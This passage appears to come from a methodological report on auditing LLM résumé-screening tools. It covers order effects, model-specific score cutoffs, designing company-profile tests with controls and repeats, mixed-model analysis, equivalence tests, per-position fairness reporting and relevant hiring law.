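When the models compared two résumés directly, all four chose the stronger one much more often when it came second. Roy and colleagues reported a difference of 58% for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek. Those two models picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. The researchers conclude that the weaker applicant was then more likely to win, but the models could also declare a tie, so the weaker applicant did not necessarily win more often. With four résumés in the prompt, the strongest did best when it came last.

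Vohra and Ravikiran found the opposite in their newer set of models, where applicants listed first gained about a tenth of a place in a ranking of four. An employer therefore can't assume that a model favours the last résumé, and has to test the model in use to learn which direction to correct for.

The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders. Tan and colleagues count a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then average the two runs. This stops either applicant from benefiting overall from the order, but it can't recover information the model didn't use. A model that always picks the second résumé gives every applicant an average of 0.5, the same as if it had carefully judged them all equal, so it helps to record how often the two orders disagree as well as the average.

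Scoring applicants separately avoids the problem, but an employer that hires by comparing applicants directly should test direct comparisons. The freelance marketplace's ranking check in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* suggests that a model may weigh attributes differently when it compares applicants side by side.

### The same number from different models

A score of 65 can mean "interview" from one model and "reject" from another. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff that best reproduced each model's own pass-or-fail answers was 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron, and 73 for both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. An employer using Nemotron with a cutoff of 65 would therefore reject some applicants whom the model would tend to pass. If the employer switched to DeepSeek and kept the same cutoff, it would interview some applicants whom DeepSeek would tend to reject.

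For two of the models, no score cutoff matched the pass-or-fail answers very well. The researchers measured the match by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of shortlisted applicants above the cutoff and the share of rejected ones below it. Balanced accuracy was 99% for Nemotron and 92% for MiniMax, but only about 80% for GPT-OSS and 78% for DeepSeek. For GPT-OSS and DeepSeek, the scores and the pass-or-fail answers are partly different judgments, so a cutoff on the scores can't reliably reproduce the answers.

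The models also gave different weight to the same qualifications. For the backend engineer, removing the evidence of database skills lowered GPT-OSS's score by about 20 points and DeepSeek's by 4. Removing the evidence of automated testing lowered GPT-OSS's score by 4 points but raised DeepSeek's by 2, although the job required automated testing.

### Adding a company profile

None of these three studies isolates the effect of a company profile. Castleman and colleagues' job descriptions do contain organisational context, since real advertisements usually include some information about the employer, but no pair of applicants was judged for two different companies. The test below extends their method, and nobody has yet run it in this form.

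Doyle and Frost apply for a job as a logistics coordinator. Their résumés are equivalent, except that Doyle has a forklift licence and Frost has a certificate in handling hazardous goods. The job description mentions neither. A third applicant, Grant, matches Doyle but lacks experience with stock-control software, which the job description requires. Only the company profile changes between tests.

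| Company profile | Doyle or Frost? | Doyle or Grant? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Equal | Doyle |
| Small warehouse where every employee must have a forklift licence | Doyle | Doyle |
| Chemicals distributor where every employee must have the hazardous-goods certificate | Frost | Doyle |
| History of the company's office building | Equal | Doyle |
| Story of how the founder once sold forklifts | Equal | Doyle |

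The correct answers follow from the axioms. The warehouse profile makes the forklift licence relevant, so Doyle now has all of Frost's relevant qualifications and one more. The chemicals profile does the same for Frost's certificate. The last profile is included because a model could pass the warehouse test just by matching the word "forklift" in the profile and the résumé. The comparison with Grant tests whether a profile distracts the model from the job's own requirements.

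The order reverses only between two employer profiles that make different qualifications relevant, as the warehouse and the distributor do. Adding a requirement to one profile can break a tie, but under the axioms it can't turn a clear winner into a clear loser. If Doyle has a relevant qualification that Frost lacks, Frost can never have everything relevant that Doyle has, however many requirements the employer adds.

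With scores instead of choices, the thing to measure is how the gap between the two applicants changes:

change in gap = (Doyle − Frost, with profile) − (Doyle − Frost, without profile)

Suppose Doyle and Frost score 74 and 73 without a profile, and 83 and 72 with the warehouse profile. The gap grows from 1 point to 11, a change of 10 points in the right direction. If the profile had raised both scores by 25 points, which is roughly what happened to GPT's copied résumé, the change would be zero. The calculation removes any shift common to both scores, as well as any slight preference the model had for a forklift licence before it read about the company.

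An auditor would need many such pairs and could then report how often the model orders a pair correctly when given a relevant profile, and the flip rate under irrelevant profiles. The flip rate would use Chen and Xiao's formula, but with the profile changed instead of the résumé rewritten. A model that ignores every profile will do perfectly on the second measure and badly on the first, while a model that reacts to any new text will do badly on the second. A failed test still doesn't show why the model failed. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains that a failed test of ordinary software leads to a particular piece of code, but the fault in a language model may lie anywhere in billions of parameters.

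The forklift licence is an easy case because the profile states the requirement outright, which most company profiles don't. The axioms don't determine whether a startup with no training programme should prefer Ellis to Morgan, since each has relevant experience that the other lacks. Such a test would require experienced recruiters to agree in advance on the right order, and they may not agree often enough. Even when Roy and colleagues highlighted the one qualification that had changed, their experts chose the intended order only 79.6% of the time.

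## How to design a test of context sensitivity

To show whether a model uses a company profile sensibly, an experiment must vary the employer and have a right answer to check the scores against. Published experiments have done one or the other, but none has done both.

The most thorough repetition is in a study of demographic bias, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026). It used 760 pairs of invented applicants across 76 occupations and varied one applicant's race, gender and age signals across eight combinations. For each combination, every model chose between the two applicants 20 times, ten times with each applicant listed first, making 121,600 choices per model.

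| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | Repeats | Models | Outcome | Standard of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varshney and Ganuthula | Company profile, length of job description | Job and résumés | None, with ten résumés per chat | GPT, Claude and Gemini, versions unnamed | Score out of 100 | None |
| Karvonen and Marks | Company text, selectivity, anti-bias instruction | Résumé, apart from name and pronouns | Four anti-bias instructions, pooled | Eight, including GPT-4o | Interview, yes or no | Equal interview rates across groups |
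| Hoffmann and colleagues | Client's size, working arrangements, recruiter's gender | Project, pay and required skills | Three, at temperature 0 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Score out of 10 | None |
| Castleman and colleagues | Applicants' qualifications, wording of instructions | Job description within each pair | Three wordings | Nine, including GPT-5 | First applicant, second or neither | Order known from construction |
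| *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations* | Presentation of the résumé | Job and qualifications | None reported | Six small open-weight models | Higher of two separate scores | Known level of competence |
| Bone and colleagues | Race, gender and age signals | Job, qualifications and rival applicant | 20 | Ten open-weight models, before and after post-training | Choice of one applicant | Equal callback rates across groups |

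A better test would combine the strengths of these studies. Castleman and colleagues knew which applicant should win, Hoffmann and colleagues changed details of the client independently, and Bone and colleagues repeated every choice. Varshney and Ganuthula made the most relevant comparison, using the same résumés with two very different employers. But they ran only one chat per context, so they couldn't separate the employer's effect from a difference between chats.

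### Why averages are not enough

Suppose four candidates apply for a job and the employer interviews anyone who scores at least 70. The table shows their scores without a company profile and with each of two profiles.

| Candidate | No profile | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adair | 62 | 70 | 75 |
| Bell | 68 | 76 | 70 |
| Cho | 71 | 79 | 66 |
| Diaz | 75 | 83 | 65 |
| Average | 69 | 77 | 69 |
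| Interviewed | Cho, Diaz | All four | Adair, Bell |

Profile A causes a level shift of 8 points. All four candidates now pass instead of two, but their order stays the same, so an employer that can interview only two would still choose Cho and Diaz. Profile B leaves the average at 69 but reverses the order, so the same employer would interview the other two.

A paired t-test on these scores would be misleading because it only tests whether the average score changed. Under profile A, every score changes by exactly 8, which is extremely strong evidence of an effect. Under profile B, the changes are +13, +2, −5 and −10. They average zero, so t is zero, and anyone who looked only at averages would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored profile B.

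The employer therefore needs each candidate's change in score as well as the average change. Subtracting the average from each candidate's change removes the shift in the overall level and leaves the differences that can change the ranking. Whether the ranking changes depends on how close the candidates' original scores were. Bell starts 3 points behind Cho and moves ahead by gaining more than 3 points on Cho, while Adair would have to gain more than 13 on Diaz.

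The reversal under profile B might even be correct, if the profile describes work that suits Adair and Bell. The numbers can't settle that.

### Predict the change before scoring

The employer should write down what it expects before it sees any scores. For each statement in the profile, the employer should specify which evidence in a résumé becomes more relevant, which applicants should score higher relative to which others, and how large a change would matter.

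Suppose a startup's profile says that new staff get no formal training. The employer might predict that applicants who have done similar work unsupervised will gain at least five points relative to otherwise equal applicants who haven't. It might also predict that the gap between two applicants who differ only in their hobbies won't change. If nobody at the company can predict how a sentence in the profile will affect scores, it probably shouldn't be in the prompt.

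Predicting the scores before running the test is safer, because it's too easy to find a reason for them afterwards. Varshney and Ganuthula called one rise in GPT's scores signal and another noise, but with no prediction to check, either label could fit either rise. *RecruitBench*, a Stanford student project by Sood, gave each of its 26 invented résumés an expected score range out of 10, such as 8.5 to 10 for a perfect match and 2.5 to 4.5 for someone who lacked a hard requirement.

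Another language model is a poor source of predictions, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more similar errors.

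Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés against job descriptions. Models from different companies differed from the human ratings in similar ways, with a correlation of about 0.65. That figure probably overstates how much the models' errors have in common, because any mistake in a human rating counts as an error for every model. The result from the multiple-choice questions is more convincing because those questions had known answers.

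### Change one element and add control texts

If a profile changes the company's name, location and culture all at once, as Karvonen and Marks's did, an effect can't be attributed to any one of them. Changing one element at a time takes only five versions of a four-element profile: the original and one for each change. A full factorial design takes 16 but also detects effects that depend on combinations of elements, which can matter a lot. Gemini's racial gap, for example, was close to zero when it reasoned before answering, but returned when the prompt also included an instruction to select only the top 10%. A sensible compromise is to test the elements one at a time, then run every combination of the two or three that seem most important.

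The test also needs an irrelevant passage of the same length, in the same position in the prompt, and at least one paraphrase of the real profile. Take the startup again, and compare an applicant who has worked unsupervised with an otherwise equal one who hasn't. These invented figures show how far the first applicant is ahead:

| Text added to the job description | Lead, in points |
|---|---:|
| None | 2 |
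| Irrelevant passage of equal length | 3 |
| Startup profile | 9 |
| Startup profile, paraphrased | 8 |
| Startup profile, but with a training programme | 4 |

Adding any text increases the lead by 1 point, so the profile's content accounts for 9 − 3 = 6 points, not 7. Paraphrasing changes the lead by only 1 point. Replacing the statement about training removes 5 of the 6 points, which is strong evidence that the model is using that statement as the employer predicted.

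An irrelevant passage may not be neutral. A history of the company's grand headquarters might suggest prestige, for example, so it's safer to use two or three passages on different subjects. The paraphrases also need checking, because rewording a profile can easily add or remove a requirement.

### Repeat the calls and fix the version

Each résumé should have its own session, so that other applicants can't influence its score, and the tester should repeat every combination of résumé and profile. The number of repeats depends on how noisy the model is. If one résumé's score has a standard deviation of s between sessions, and the tester runs n sessions under each of two profiles, the standard error of the change is

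s × √(2/n)

With ten sessions, the median standard deviation in Webster's audit (2.6 points) gives a standard error of about 1.2. The highest (9.8) gives 4.4, which is too large to detect most effects in this field. An employer can run a small pilot to find out which standard deviation is closer to its own.

The one exception to separate sessions is when the employer's system scores résumés in batches. The test then has to use batches too, because that's how real applicants will be scored, and it has to shuffle the résumés each time. The test should also use the real system's temperature, because a test at temperature 0 would understate the variation at a higher setting.

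The tester should report the exact model version, not just "GPT" or "Claude". Sood used the version of GPT-5.2 dated 11 December 2025 for every language-model run, so another researcher could in principle repeat the work. The tester should also run the employer profiles in random order. If all the startup calls ran on Monday and all the multinational calls on Friday, an unannounced change to the software on Wednesday would look like a context effect.

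Testing one model on one job takes 2,000 calls with 40 résumés, the five prompts in the startup example, and ten sessions for each pairing of résumé and prompt.

### A model for the scores

The results can then go into one equation. For résumé i, context j and session k,

score = μ + Rᵢ + Cⱼ + (RC)ᵢⱼ + Sₖ + e

where μ is the overall average. The other terms answer different questions:

| Term | Question it answers |
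|---|---|
| R, résumé | Which applicants score higher whoever the employer is? |
| C, context | Does a profile raise or lower everyone's score? |
| RC, interaction | Which applicants gain or lose more than the others under a profile? |
| S, session | Do all the scores in one session run high or low together? |
| e, residual | How much do scores vary for no identified reason? |

A level shift appears in the context term, C, and a reordering appears in the interaction term, RC. Under profile A, the interaction is zero for all four candidates. Under profile B, C is zero and the interaction accounts for nearly all the variation in scores. Adair averages 68.5 across the two contexts, with an interaction of −6.5 without the profile and +6.5 with it. The other candidates average 69, 68.5 and 70, so the résumé term is close to zero.

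With a single score for each résumé under each profile, the interaction and the residual are impossible to separate. Suppose the score changes have a standard deviation of 4.2 points across résumés, and repeated scores for the same résumé have a standard deviation of 3. With one session per profile, noise alone would give the changes a standard deviation of 3 × √2 ≈ 4.2, so there may be no reordering at all. With ten sessions, noise would contribute only 1.3, and the real differences between résumés would have a standard deviation of

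√(4.2² − 1.3²) ≈ 4.0

The same spread of changes is worthless evidence in one design and good evidence in the other.

If every session contains only one résumé, the session term S and e both change with every score, so only their combined size can be measured. Scoring a batch of résumés in each session allows S and e to be estimated separately.

The interaction becomes much more informative when the tester divides it into the predicted part and the rest:

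(RC)ᵢⱼ = λFᵢⱼ + remainder

F is 1 if the employer predicted that profile j would help applicant i, and 0 otherwise. λ is then the number of points that applicants predicted to benefit gained relative to the others, much like the interaction between firm size and experience that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated. A good recruiter's scores might show a large λ and a small remainder. If λ is near zero and the remainder is large, the profile is changing applicants' relative scores for reasons that the employer never specified.

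Statisticians usually fit this as a mixed model, which treats the résumés and sessions as samples from larger populations, so the conclusions can extend to similar résumés that weren't in the test. An ordinary regression can also work if its standard errors account for related scores. Bone and colleagues grouped their standard errors by applicant pair, because the 160 choices that each model made about one pair aren't independent.

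### Testing for insensitivity

An employer can use an equivalence test to show that a model ignores something, such as an irrelevant passage. The test starts from the assumption that the effect is large enough to matter, and rejects that assumption only if the data rule it out. A non-significant t-test isn't enough, because a t-test starts from the assumption that there is no effect.

The tester first chooses a margin, the largest change in score that would be harmless. If the margin is 3 points, the tester then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall of 3 points or more and the other to rule out a rise of 3 points or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the data support a claim of insensitivity. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between −3 and +3.

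Varshney and Ganuthula's figures for the copied résumé give these intervals:

| Model and profile | Average change | 90% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude, multinational | −2.9 | −7.8 to +2.0 |
| Claude, startup | +3.9 | −0.4 to +8.2 |
| Gemini, startup | +0.8 | −1.3 to +2.9 |

Claude fails both times, although Varshney and Ganuthula describe it as the model that adapts least. Only Gemini's response to the startup passes, and it passes narrowly. Even that result isn't good evidence, because the calculation treats ten scores from one chat as independent.

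A margin of 3 points is not always strict. If applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 11 and the cutoff is at the average, a 3-point shift moves about 11% of applicants across the cutoff, and a 1-point shift moves about 4%. But a stricter margin requires more résumés. If score changes vary between résumés as much as GPT's did (a standard deviation of 6.4), and the true average change is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires about 40 résumés with a margin of 3 points and about 350 with a margin of 1.

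The average change doesn't show whether applicants were reordered, so profile B would pass this test in a large enough sample. The tester should therefore set a second margin for reordering. One way is to record how often pairs of applicants swap places when the tester reruns the identical prompt, then check that adding the irrelevant passage raises this rate by no more than, say, 2 percentage points.

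A model's scores shouldn't change in response to irrelevant passages, paraphrases or applicants' names. When a profile contains a real job requirement, the scores should respond to it, so the employer should look for a positive λ.

### Report each position separately

A model can treat applicants differently in two jobs and look fair when someone adds the jobs together. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. With invented numbers:

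| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended |
|---|---:|---:|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Both | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

The combined rates are equal, but a Black applicant for the finance job has only 60% of a White applicant's chance.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, which one vendor, pymetrics, screened between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks, and an algorithm, which was not a language model, recommended them or didn't. For each client, pymetrics trained the algorithm to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from other people in its database. The employer's influence therefore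 came from its existing staff, which is close to the matching that Billsberry and Vleugels warn about.

Across all positions, the vendor recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 had a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference. After they corrected for the number of positions tested, 82 remained, or 10.6%. These positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the corrected figure was 5.3% of positions, which received about 15% of all applications from Asian applicants.

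The 26% is a share of Black applicants' applications, though Stanford HAI's summary describes it as a share of the applicants. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position was 30.7%.

The jobs and applicants differed as well as the companies, so these disparities can't be attributed to company profile alone. The researchers had no measure of applicants' quality, so the disparities also don't show that the algorithm rejected better people. About 60% of applicants hadn't stated their race, so the true number of affected positions could well be higher. Still, the study gives strong reason not to rely on a single fairness figure for a whole vendor or company.

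Accuracy also varies by position. Sood tested GPT-5.2 on candidates whom recruiters had put forward for 18 startup jobs. With a basic prompt, F1, which combines the share of the model's picks that were right with the share of the right candidates it picked, ranged from 0 to 0.84 across jobs. An employer should therefore report the level shift, the predicted and unpredicted reordering, and any demographic gap for each position. It should also correct for the number of positions, as Bommasani and colleagues did, because otherwise a few will look bad by chance.

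### What the law requires

US, New York City and EU rules all apply to hiring software, but none specifically requires employers to test whether a company profile changes the software's scores. In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers discriminatory outcomes from any selection method, and federal guidelines assess adverse impact job by job. A ratio between groups' selection rates below four-fifths can start an investigation but doesn't by itself prove a violation. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, stresses that employers remain accountable for decisions made with AI. Enforcement has been less certain since Executive Order 14281 called liability for discriminatory outcomes into question in 2025. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit and public disclosure for certain automated hiring tools. However, Bommasani and colleagues point out that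 the city's guidance lets vendors pool data from several employers, which can hide the disparities the researchers found. The EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, which creates duties for providers and the employers that use it. Bommasani and colleagues, writing in May 2026, say those duties start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to delay them, so employers should check which date now applies.

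### What remains out of reach

The biggest gap is that none of the experiments in the comparison table measured job performance, so even a correct prediction about λ shows only that the model did what the employer wanted. Sood came closest to a real outcome by recording which of 1,594 candidates reached an interview. When the prompt included a persona based on a conversation with the hiring manager, the chance that GPT-5.2 ranked a random candidate who got an interview above a random one who didn't rose from 62% to 66%. With 470 candidates in the test, each figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the gain could be chance. The same hiring teams also made the interview decisions, so a model can predict those decisions better by learning a manager's prejudices as well as the job's needs.

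Artificial company profiles make the test cleaner than real hiring. Castleman and colleagues found that models chose the better applicant 85% of the time when the applicants differed in an educational credential, and 81% when they differed in a soft skill such as curiosity. Real company profiles mention many soft qualities, so a model that applies an invented licence requirement perfectly may do worse with "we value initiative". Models may also recognise an artificial test, as those in Vohra and Ravikiran's study often did when asked.

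Employers that buy screening software often can't see its prompt. They can still vary the company description they submit and compare the scores, but they won't know whether the software passes the description to the model in full, shortens it, adds instructions or leaves it out. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics algorithms that each served positions at more than one company, so someone who applied to two companies sharing an algorithm could get the same score from both. An employer should ask its vendor for the prompt and the dated model version, and test more often if the vendor refuses.

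A result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Castleman and colleagues designed their method for repeated use, with new job descriptions each time so that the test can't have been in a model's training data. Between full tests, an employer could run a small, unchanging set of résumés and profiles every week. A sudden jump in those scores would suggest that the vendor had changed something, even if it hadn't announced a change.
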